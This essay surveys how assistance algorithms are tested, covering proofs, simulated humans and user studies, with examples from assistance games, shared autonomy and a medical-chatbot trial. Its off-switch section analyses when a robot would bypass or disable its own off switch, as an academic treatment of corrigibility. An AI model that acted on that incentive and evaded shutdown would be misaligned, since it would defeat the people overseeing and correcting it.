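# Whether theory and algorithms for human-AI assistance should come before user studies, and what counts as adequate evidence

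## Assistance algorithms and the ways they are tested

An assistance algorithm chooses an AI system's actions to help a person better achieve their own goal. The system may be a robot arm, a partner in a video game or a chatbot. It usually doesn't know the goal at the start, which causes most of the difficulty. Researchers often publish these algorithms with proofs and tests on simulated humans, which are programs that stand in for the person, before any real person has used the system. They disagree about whether this work should come before user studies and how much the proofs and simulations establish.

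In a simple example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a person on a grid wants to reach a particular square but is hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant can move the blocks. It sees the person and the blocks but has no information about the destination. The usual approach, goal inference, assigns a probability to each candidate destination and revises it after each of the person's steps. The assistant in *AvE* instead ignores the destination and moves blocks to increase the number of different situations the person could bring about.

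The test used 100 trials with random destinations. With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, goal inference succeeded in every trial when it had two candidate destinations and one was correct. It succeeded in 50 percent of trials when every square was a candidate, and in 55 percent when it had two candidates and neither was correct. The assistant that ignored the destination succeeded every time but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 for goal inference when one of the two candidates was correct.

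The "person" in these trials was a program that heads straight for its destination. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the true destination. The program walked up to the block and waited there, giving no further clue, until time ran out at 1,000 steps. A real person might back away, circle the block or try to push it, and any of these would give the assistant more evidence of the goal. The 50 percent figure therefore applies to goal inference paired with this program, and we can't tell from the grid trials what it would be with people. Du and colleagues did run a study with 20 people, but it used a different task, the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and an approximation of their method that takes less computation.

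*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) used the same grid with up to ten blocks. On the harder versions, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant acting at random, and a new method did much better. The human was still simulated, and the paper lists the lack of tests with real people among its limitations.

### The main kinds of assistance

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, defines it as a game in which two players receive identical payoffs, which depend on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human observes. To play well, the assistant therefore has a reason to learn θ. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built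 an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a block-building game, where θ is the plan of a house and more than 10^400 plans are possible. When their assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

In shared autonomy, human and machine jointly control a device. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, consider a robot arm on a wheelchair. The arm's movement is a weighted average of two commands:

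movement = w × (robot's command) + (1 − w) × (person's command)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot becomes more confident about the person's task. Many such systems choose from a fixed list of tasks, and Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, examined what happens when the person's task is not on the list. The probabilities of the listed tasks must sum to one, so the closest match can receive nearly all of the probability even if it fits poorly. In one of their trials, the robot's belief in a wrong goal rose quickly to 1. Under a common rule for setting w, this would have left the person with no control.

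To infer a person's goal from their movements, the robot needs a human model, meaning the assumptions about how people act that a proof or a simulated human relies on. Zurek and colleagues use the most common one, which treats people as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β sets how reliably they do so. The probability of a movement ξ is proportional to exp(−β C(ξ)), where C(ξ) is its cost given the goal. At β = 0 every movement is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the lowest-cost one. To handle a task missing from the robot's list of goals, Zurek and colleagues estimate β separately for each goal on the list. If β is low for every goal, none of them explains what the person is doing, and the robot hands back control.

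Goal-free assistance, the approach in the grid example, tries to widen the person's options. The quantity it raises is called empowerment. For a situation s, Du and colleagues define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state those actions lead to, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much the choice of actions determines the outcome. The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. More options are not always what the person wants. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in the landing game, the automatic copilot overrode the player and hovered. There is also the matter of whose options count: *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can leave a bystander with fewer possible futures.

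Two other kinds of assistance algorithm are simpler. In learning to defer, a system decides which cases to handle itself and which to hand to a person, as when a program reads routine scans and passes the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Conversational assistants help through text. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, but Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters can be fooled into approving an unhelpful answer, and suggest treating a conversation as an assistance game in which each message is a move.

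### What each form of test measures

A proof establishes what follows from a human model. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of T rounds. In each round the human sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The measure of failure is assistance regret:

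regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

For α = 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, they give efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

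The guarantee covers a pair of algorithms, one of which the human must follow. Each round, the human runs a procedure that chooses policies for both players, then plays the human's policy. The human's preferences may change over time, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot change them. The first condition describes human behavior poorly, and the second fails whenever help changes people's preferences. The impossibility result is more robust because it holds whatever efficient procedure the human follows. No experiment could establish this result, because it covers every efficient method.

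A scripted simulated human follows rules that the researcher writes down. Jonnavittula and Losey's adds random noise to the correct joystick command. They increased the noise to see whether the robot still helped, and it did at the levels they tried. Tests of this kind measure how well an algorithm handles a known fault, and the choice of fault can change the conclusion. Before their study with people, Du and colleagues tested the landing game with several defective simulated pilots. One took a wrong action 30 percent of the time, and it landed 30.7 percent of its attempts with the empowerment copilot and 8.5 percent with an ordinary one. Another tended to repeat its last action, and its results with the two copilots were about the same, at 37.3 and 38.4 percent.

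Other simulated humans learn from recordings of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and trained programs to predict each next action. With the best of these human models, their assistant cut the number of actions the simulated player needed from 245 to 179. This kind of test measures performance with people and situations like those in the recordings. The builders worked alone in half the sessions and with an expert human helper in the other half, so the recordings don't show how people react to the AI assistant being tested. How well any of these programs predicts real behavior has to be tested separately.

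The newest kind of simulated human is a language model prompted to play the person. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a possible test in which one model acts as someone with a task to finish, the assistant tries to help, and another model judges whether the task was completed. This would show whether an assistant can draw out and satisfy requests as a language model phrases them. Such tests cost little and can cover a wide range of tasks, but no people take part in them.

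A user study is a test in which real people use the system. It is controlled when the researchers assign conditions so that their effects can be compared. A controlled study can be small. Zurek and colleagues had 11 people, most with a technical background, steer a simulated arm from a keyboard, and each of them tried every method in a balanced order. That was enough to show that their method beat an older one on tasks missing from the robot's list. A small study can detect large effects like this one and reveal controls that people cannot operate. It is much less able to detect subtle effects or show who else would benefit. Jonnavittula and Losey want to help people living with physical disabilities, but their participants were ten members of a university community with an average age of 22.

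People can also report experiences that a program cannot. *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (Newman, Carlberg and Desai, 2020) describes a larger web study in which participants tidied a virtual house while the display suggested the shortest route. Those who followed the suggestions traveled less, which a scripted user could also have shown. They also felt less in control of their actions, yet participants still said they preferred the optimal help to a system without it.

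In observational studies of real use, researchers watch what happens when people use the system for their own purposes over weeks or months. Jonnavittula and Losey expect users to adapt. For example, someone who trusts the robot arm may stop steering and let it do the work. In their study, each participant performed each new task nine times, which gave such habits little time to form. Observation can detect these habits, but researchers who don't assign people to conditions have difficulty telling what the assistant caused.

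In any test of an assistant, the comparison determines what the result can show. Augmentation means that a person with the AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. If a radiologist becomes more accurate with a program's help but remains less accurate than the program alone, that is augmentation without synergy. In the study of the landing game, Du and colleagues compared two copilots with each other, so the result is evidence that one is better than the other but does not measure augmentation. Laidlaw and colleagues included a condition in which people built alone, and found that people needed fewer actions with the assistant.

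Effect size, written g, is the difference between conditions divided by the spread of the scores. People in the landing game succeeded 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment copilot, with spreads of 9 and 7 points. This gives a g of about 2, a very large effect. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's results with simulated humans and with real people. It can't be measured for the block-moving grid, which had only one of the two kinds of test.

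### Three questions and four positions

The complaint that nobody has tested an algorithm on people may be about whether the research should have begun with user studies, whether the paper has enough evidence to be published, or whether anyone should rely on the system yet.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Newman and colleagues computed their assistance without a person in the loop, but insisted that a realistic evaluation needs either a person or a very faithful model of one. They could consistently put the algorithm first and still refuse to judge it without either. *AvE* appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with a successful user study, and still said that real-world use would require safety procedures and strict certification. Someone might also think a proof about assistance games is worth publishing but does not justify installing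 an algorithm in a wheelchair.

Four positions recur in the dispute. The first is that theory and algorithms should come first, because they show what is possible and which methods are worth the expense of a study. The second is that testing with real people is essential, because a claim to help people isn't adequately supported until people have used the system. The third is that researchers should study people before building anything, since an algorithm based on a mistaken model of humans may solve the wrong problem. The fourth is that the evidence should match the claim, with proofs for theorems, simulations for claims about performance with simulated humans, and studies with real people for claims about benefit to people.

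## The case for working out theory and algorithms first

Researchers who put theory first think user studies should wait until a method has passed checks by proof and simulation. Some faults follow from how designers define an assistant's goal, and a proof can reveal those before anyone builds the assistant. Simulation can reveal others, because the researcher knows what the simulated human wants and can repeat a trial thousands of times, whereas user studies take up people's time and usually test one version of a system. These researchers don't usually deny that an assistant must eventually be tested with real users.

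### Finding faults by proof

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that tries to help a person would let that person turn it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

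Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields, on average,

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

A person who knows the action's value and never errs will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

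This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. If the person errs more often than that, a robot that maximizes expected value will bypass them.

The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's chance of being wrong. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting yields 2p − 1 and waiting yields p − e, so waiting is better when the person's error rate e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for any set of possible values. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer unless the person is perfectly rational. If the person is rational and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

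This incentive would be hard to detect in a user study. A laboratory robot usually can't disable its own off switch, so it behaves the same with or without the incentive, and adding participants doesn't help. The proof covers what the robot would do if it could disable the switch. It also shows designers the cause, which is the robot's certainty about what people want.

Making an overconfident robot less certain makes it easier to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it ineffective. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

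The proof does not give a value for e. To study imperfect people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable person, the reverse of the β that Zurek and colleagues estimate in shared autonomy. Such a person rarely errs when much is at stake and chooses almost at random when little is. In the example above, e reaches 0.4 when β is about 2.5. However large β is, e never exceeds one half. Real people can do worse than chance, for instance when a display misleads them about what the robot is about to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

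Measuring e for a particular group of users and a particular decision requires data on people. Someone who puts theory first can accept this and reply that, without the threshold, nobody would know how precisely to measure e. If a robot is 60 percent sure, it makes no difference whether people err 10 or 20 percent of the time, because both figures are below the threshold of 40 percent. If the robot is 85 percent sure, the threshold is 15 percent, so the same difference determines whether it should defer.

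The result also depends on the model's assumptions about the situation. In the 2016 game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person communicate preferences to the robot first. It similarly concludes that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof assumes that both sides start from the same known probabilities, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice.

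Proofs can also find faults in systems that seem to work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The robot reads each of the person's moves as the move of someone working alone, which is the usual method of goal inference. At one stage, a person who wants shape A has only one sensible move, a block on the side. For shape B, a block on the side and a block on top are equally good, so a person who wants B places one on the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then by Bayes' rule a block on the side raises it to at most

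b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this stays below one half and the robot builds B. A block on top also leads to B. The person therefore cannot get shape A, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

If the robot starts with even odds, the same move raises its probability for A to two thirds and it builds the right shape. A user study that began from even odds would have found that the system worked. The proof shows which starting odds lead to failure. It also suggests a fix: if the robot expects the person to choose moves that signal the intended shape, it can tell the two shapes apart after one move. This fix adds an assumption about people that a proof can't check.

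### Why an early user study can mislead

To measure how much an assistant loses by misreading someone, a researcher has to know what that person wanted. Real people often can't state this fully, and the off-switch game assumes they can't. With a simulated human, the researcher sets the goal and so can compute the loss exactly. The researcher can also hold the human's behavior fixed while changing one part of the assistant, which is impossible with real people because they learn and get tired.

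Researchers can recover some of this advantage in user studies by assigning goals to participants. But participants may care less about an assigned goal than about one of their own, or follow it more consistently than they would follow their own in ordinary use.

A second reason to wait is that user studies take up participants' time, and a poor assistant could harm participants in some groups. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes a system that guides people through washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged the system's choices useful before any claim about benefit to patients. Such a review is weaker evidence than a patient trial, but it can catch bad advice without exposing patients to it.

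The third argument is that failure in an early test is weak evidence against the idea being tested. Its best-known statement comes from human-computer interaction. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) objected to their field's expectation that every paper on a new design should include a usability test, though they had run and recommended such tests for decades.

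Greenberg and Buxton distinguish a sketch, which conveys the core of an idea and leaves much unfinished, from a prototype, which approximates a finished product. When a sketch is running software, reviewers easily mistake it for a prototype. Usability tests are better at finding problems than benefits. An unfinished radical design will have many problems and may lose to a polished conventional one, so its designers drop it or fix the problems one by one without trying alternatives that might have been better. Greenberg and Buxton call the latter getting the design right before getting the right design.

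Greenberg and Buxton take their examples from the history of computing. Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad (1963) shaped computer graphics, but nobody evaluated it with users. Greenberg and Buxton think it would probably have done badly, because its light pen, buttons and knobs were complicated to use and its display was poor. Vannevar Bush never built the Memex, a system of linked microfilm records he described in 1945, but it later inspired hypertext and the web. A usability test would have covered office and research tasks, and so would have missed most of what people now do with linked documents.

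These cases show that an important idea can succeed without an early user test. They don't show how often early tests do harm, because Greenberg and Buxton chose them from among the successes. Many untested designs of the same period failed, and early testing might have saved their inventors years of work. Assistance algorithms also differ from new kinds of computer, whose uses nobody can foresee, because they are designed to help someone with a known task, such as landing a spacecraft or tidying a house, and a test on that task is informative.

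Greenberg and Buxton also say that researchers often look for one situation in which a new technique beats an old one and report that as validation. Almost any technique wins somewhere, so this is weak science, and a better test would try to make the technique fail. The same objection applies to simulation, where a researcher who writes both the simulated human and the assistant has even more freedom to find a favorable situation. In the block-moving grid, for example, the scripted person waited beside a blocked square for the rest of the trial, which shows how much can depend on the script.

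As alternatives, they suggest design rationales, case studies, scenarios of use and critiques by experienced designers, rather than proofs or simulations. They also want authors to explain what else they considered and what problems they expect. They say that dropping usability testing altogether would be just as inappropriate. Their essay supports delaying a user study until it can answer a useful question, but it doesn't support replacing the study with theory.

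### Assistance games from 2016 to 2025

Assistance games are probably the best test case for the theory-first view, because the mathematics came first and a successful user study on a complex task followed nine years later.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper that set out the formal model, showed that people have a reason to teach the robot. In its example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, the best choice on their own turn is two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone will take this as a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's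 turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The same calculation holds for anyone who values a paperclip between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Many methods for learning goals from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task well. The example shows that a robot built on this assumption gives its users a reason to violate it. The paper concluded that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

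That is a prediction about people, but the paper's experiments used only simulated ones. In a navigation task on a grid, a simulated human that chose its path to inform the robot did better on every measure than one that went straight for the highest reward, across 500 random sets of preferences for each condition. The robot learned most when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed random behavior, and it learned less if it assumed perfect behavior because too many different preferences would then lead to the same path.

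The model was very hard to compute with. Solving a general game between two players with private information can take time that grows doubly exponentially. Since only the human has private information in an assistance game, the 2016 paper could replace the two players with a single coordinator who plans for both. This greatly reduces the computation, but at each step the coordinator must still choose a human action for every goal the human might have. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The paper also acknowledged that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's plan.

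*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the exponential number of combinations by using the fact that the human knows the goal and everything the robot knows. It also allowed for humans who are not perfectly rational. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, work on assistance games before theirs used only small grids, about ten or fewer possible goals, and unrealistic tasks such as collecting gemstones. Their house-building game is far larger.

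They first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training method that makes a neural network more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The assistant received +1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. Early in training, it had little information about the house, so most of its blocks were wrong. The reward also depended on what the human did, which made it hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Over 1,000 trials on unfamiliar houses, the simulated human used 203 actions with this assistant and 200 alone. Changes to the network, reward and training reduced the number with the assistant to 191 at best.

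This episode supports the theory-first view well. Participants in a user study of the PPO assistant would have spent hours beside a helper that did nothing, and readers might have concluded that assistance games were a bad way to train assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues could trace the fault to the training method because they kept the game, the houses and the simulated human the same and changed only the algorithm. With the new algorithm, AssistanceZero, the simulated human used 158 actions and the assistant built 27 percent of the house.

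AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero searches through possible sequences of moves, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate how good each position is. This search requires information about the situation each move leads to and the reward it earns. An assistant has neither, because the next situation depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the person's goal.

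AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both. The network reads the history of play and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each action the person might take next
- for every location in the grid, a probability for each type of block that might belong there

To evaluate a possible action, the program draws a likely human action from the third output and averages the reward over the goals it considers possible:

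expected reward = sum over θ of [ reward if the goal is θ × probability of θ given the history ]

If the program estimates a 60 percent chance that a block belongs in a certain place, putting it there has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same calculation as in the off-switch example. The program repeats this many times, looking further ahead along the more promising sequences of actions, so it can compare placing the block now with waiting to see what the person builds next. Because it predicts the house one location at a time, it doesn't have to list all the possible houses.

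After a batch of games with the simulated human, the program adjusts the network. It moves the first output toward the actions that the search chose, the second toward the reward that followed, the third toward what the human did, and the fourth toward what the house actually looked like. Adjusting the fourth requires the true goal, which is known in every game with a simulated human. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, the assistant performed just as well, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

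*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024) appeared at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract reported success with simulated humans and did not mention a user study. The full ICML paper of 2025 included one.

Sixteen participants each had a different house to build, shown as a transparent blueprint that the assistants could not see. None of the assistants had encountered the houses before. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT assistant had first learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert helper, similar to the early stages of chatbot training.

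| Condition | Actions by the simulated human | Helpfulness rating by real participants, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 245 | – |
| SFT assistant | 241 | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | – | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The ranges on the ratings are 90 percent confidence intervals. The two AI assistants ranked in the same order in the simulated trials and among participants, with a wide gap between them. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone, so the study found augmentation as well as a difference between assistants. They were also impressed by how well it learned from their corrections.

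Sixteen people are enough to establish a difference in ratings as large as this one. The result on the number of actions is less secure because it comes from a one-sided test at the lenient 5 percent level. The blueprint also fixed each person's goal, so the study can't show how well the assistant would handle someone changing their mind. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings shape the assistant's behavior. They explain that raters would have to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, whose usefulness is hard to assess in isolation. The study therefore shows an advantage over the first stage of the usual training, but not how AssistanceZero would compare with the complete process.

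### Whether the order was necessary

The user study succeeded after the theory and the simulations, but one success can't show that it needed them to come first. Nobody knows what would have happened if researchers had begun testing small assistance games on people in 2017. The work also didn't strictly follow that order, since data from real players influenced the final assistant before the user study began. The simulated human used to train it combined planning with imitation of recorded players, because simulated players that only maximized reward behaved unlike people.

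An earlier project is harder to fit into the theory-first account. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) built an assistant that could not observe its users' goals. They tested it with human subjects in two game-like environments and also applied it to finding folders on a computer desktop. In all three settings, it substantially reduced the user's effort with only modest computation. The 2016 paper treats their model as a special case of its own. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues modeled the person as part of the environment, while the 2016 paper modeled the person as a player who might teach the assistant.

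In 2014 Fern and colleagues published a journal paper under the same title, with a proof that choosing the best action in such problems is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means the problems almost certainly have no efficient general solution, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described the general problem as intractable in 2026. But an approximate assistant was already saving people effort in 2007, so useful tests with people did not have to wait for an exact solution, and still don't.

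The 2007 tests don't show that earlier user studies would have produced AssistanceZero. Computation held back the house-building assistant, and watching people build houses would not have fixed PPO. Working on algorithms first was sensible for that part of the problem, and probably unavoidable.

The delay held back work on the parts of the problem that concerned people. The 2016 paper predicted that experienced users would teach, which could have been tested with small games that had a handful of goals. Shared-autonomy researchers were running studies on that scale, such as the one by Zurek and colleagues with 11 participants. Ten years later, theorists still disagree about whether a robot should assume that its user means to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note the objection that such a robot may do badly when the assumption is false. They answer that it is more responsive to the person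 either way, and support this with proofs and a simple block-building example. Measurements of how often users of these systems actually teach would be more direct evidence.

During the same years, RLHF became the dominant way of training AI assistants, while assistance games remained what Laidlaw and colleagues called "a poorly studied method". An early study showing that people benefited from even a small assistance game might have attracted more researchers to the approach, and might also have revealed problems that the theory had missed. Such evidence would have been useful before 2025, although there is no way to tell how much difference it would have made.

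Researchers can collect much of the missing information without a finished assistant. To estimate e in the off-switch example, they could describe a robot's proposed actions to people, some of them harmful, and count how often people allow the harmful ones or stop the good ones. These rates would differ between experts and novices and between clear and confusing descriptions. A study like this could have started in 2016, alongside the work on algorithms, and theorists could have used its results to decide which human models were worth developing.

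## The case for requiring real people

A trial with a simulated human measures how well an assistant works with a program, but readers usually want to know whether it helps people. People phrase requests badly, ignore good advice and stop cooperating with partners they distrust. Those who want tests with real people argue that a trial without these behaviors does not measure how well the assistant helps people. Even with better simulated humans, researchers would still need real people to check how accurate the simulations were.

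Two position papers at ICML make this case for machine learning as a whole. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that researchers should increasingly use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system, instead of mostly measuring whether the system can do the task in the person's place. Both papers are mainly about benchmarks that test a model alone, such as exam questions, but their reasoning also applies to assistance algorithms.

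### Scoring the person and the AI together

A centaur evaluation specifies who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, summarizes the outcome as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, L is the number of minutes of human time and Y is performance on the task. The person working alone scores f(0, L) and the AI alone scores f(K, 0). There is augmentation if f(K, L) is greater than f(0, L), and synergy if it is greater than both. A benchmark that a model takes alone supplies only f(K, 0), which settles neither question.

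Tests of assistance algorithms on simulated humans measure a joint result but use no human time. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's scheme allows simulated humans to fill the human role, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab concedes that no widely trusted simulations exist yet.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software. Their study would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source projects: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The researchers would record how many problems were solved under each condition, how long that took, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve a separate set of problems without help before and after the session, to show whether working with the AI had made them more or less skilled. A scripted simulated human can't show this, because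 its skill changes only if the programmer makes it change.

### Whether benchmarks steer research toward replacing people

Both papers also object to tests without people because such tests affect what researchers build. Researchers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so if benchmarks measure how well a model does a human task alone, models will get better at working alone, and employers will find it easier to use them in place of workers than alongside them. Haupt writes on the project page, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." The economic part of the argument is older. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before from AI that imitates and replaces them. He warns that replacement could leave people with little bargaining power over how the gains are shared.

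It is well accepted that benchmarks influence research, but the later steps in the argument have much less support. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic models of automation seldom include leaderboards, publication norms or benchmark design, so nobody has measured how much changing benchmarks would affect workers. A model that does better alone may also be a better helper, since a chatbot with more medical knowledge can give a patient more information. Kulveit and colleagues also cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, which automatically classified 52 percent of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47 percent in 2025. The share rose while most benchmarks still tested models alone. These figures neither support nor refute the argument, because they cover one company over a short period and the share might have risen faster under other benchmarks.

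The argument applies less directly to assistance research, which already aims to help people and already scores the human and AI on their joint results. But there is a similar risk that researchers who test only on simulated humans will produce assistants that suit simulated humans and not real people, as has happened in some cases.

### Medical advice from chatbots

The clearest such case is a randomized trial led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute and published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain each had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or going to the hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

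The figures below come from a Reuters story, Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at least as good as people using the models | at least as good as people using the models |

In the notation above, f(K, 0) was 94.9 percent for identifying conditions, while f(K, L) was under 34.5 percent and no higher than f(0, L). The models identified most conditions correctly on their own, but people gained nothing measurable from access to them. Without the control group, a reader could mistake 34.5 percent for an improvement on what people manage by themselves.

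The gap was much smaller for the next step, about 12 percentage points compared with 60, partly because the models were not very good at this step even without users. Anyone who looked only at the score for identifying conditions would have greatly overestimated how safe the advice was, with or without users.

The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations in detail. People often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, and the chatbot sometimes gave misleading answers. Two users described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One called it the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to the hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often didn't know what information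 the model needed, and they struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both.

The Oxford team also compared these results with standard tests that involve no real users. Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients. Unlike those patients, the study's participants often left out relevant details and sometimes misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's advice, according to *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, an agency report in The New Indian Express. Tests with simulated patients that answer every question fully would not have revealed the missing details, and tests that stop once the chatbot gives its advice would not have revealed how people misunderstood or ignored it. A better simulated patient might reproduce all of these failures, but its designer would have to know about them first.

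The trial's participants asked about invented symptoms, and someone worried about their own health might ask more questions or describe the problem better. The models are also out of date. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that current models answer health questions much better than the one in the trial. That may be true, but we still don't know how well their users would do. The old models already identified the condition 94.9 percent of the time when they worked alone, so more medical knowledge could add only about 5 percentage points. A larger gain would have to come from the conversation, for instance if the model asked about symptoms people forget to mention. We would need another trial with people to find out whether newer models do this well enough.

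### Partners in a card game

People in the medical trial did worse than testing without human participants had suggested. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners in the card game Hanabi and found something that a score could not have shown.

Two Hanabi players work together to stack cards of five colors in order, for up to 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and can share information only through a limited number of hints about color or number. A good partner therefore has to work out why the other person gave a particular hint.

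One partner, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. The other, Other-Play, was trained by reinforcement learning with a method designed for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. In earlier tests it had averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself and 22.5 with AI partners it had not trained with, the best result of any Hanabi program with unfamiliar partners. It had averaged 15.8 with people, though only in a small group and with two arrangements of the deck. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

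Twenty-nine people played three games with each partner, in a balanced order, without being told which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but when participants compared the two partners directly, they favored SmartBot on every question except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, while novices rated the two about the same.

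Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had done much better with Other-Play. One experienced player scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another participant complained that Other-Play threw away cards they had given it hints about. Some found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up on cooperating with it.

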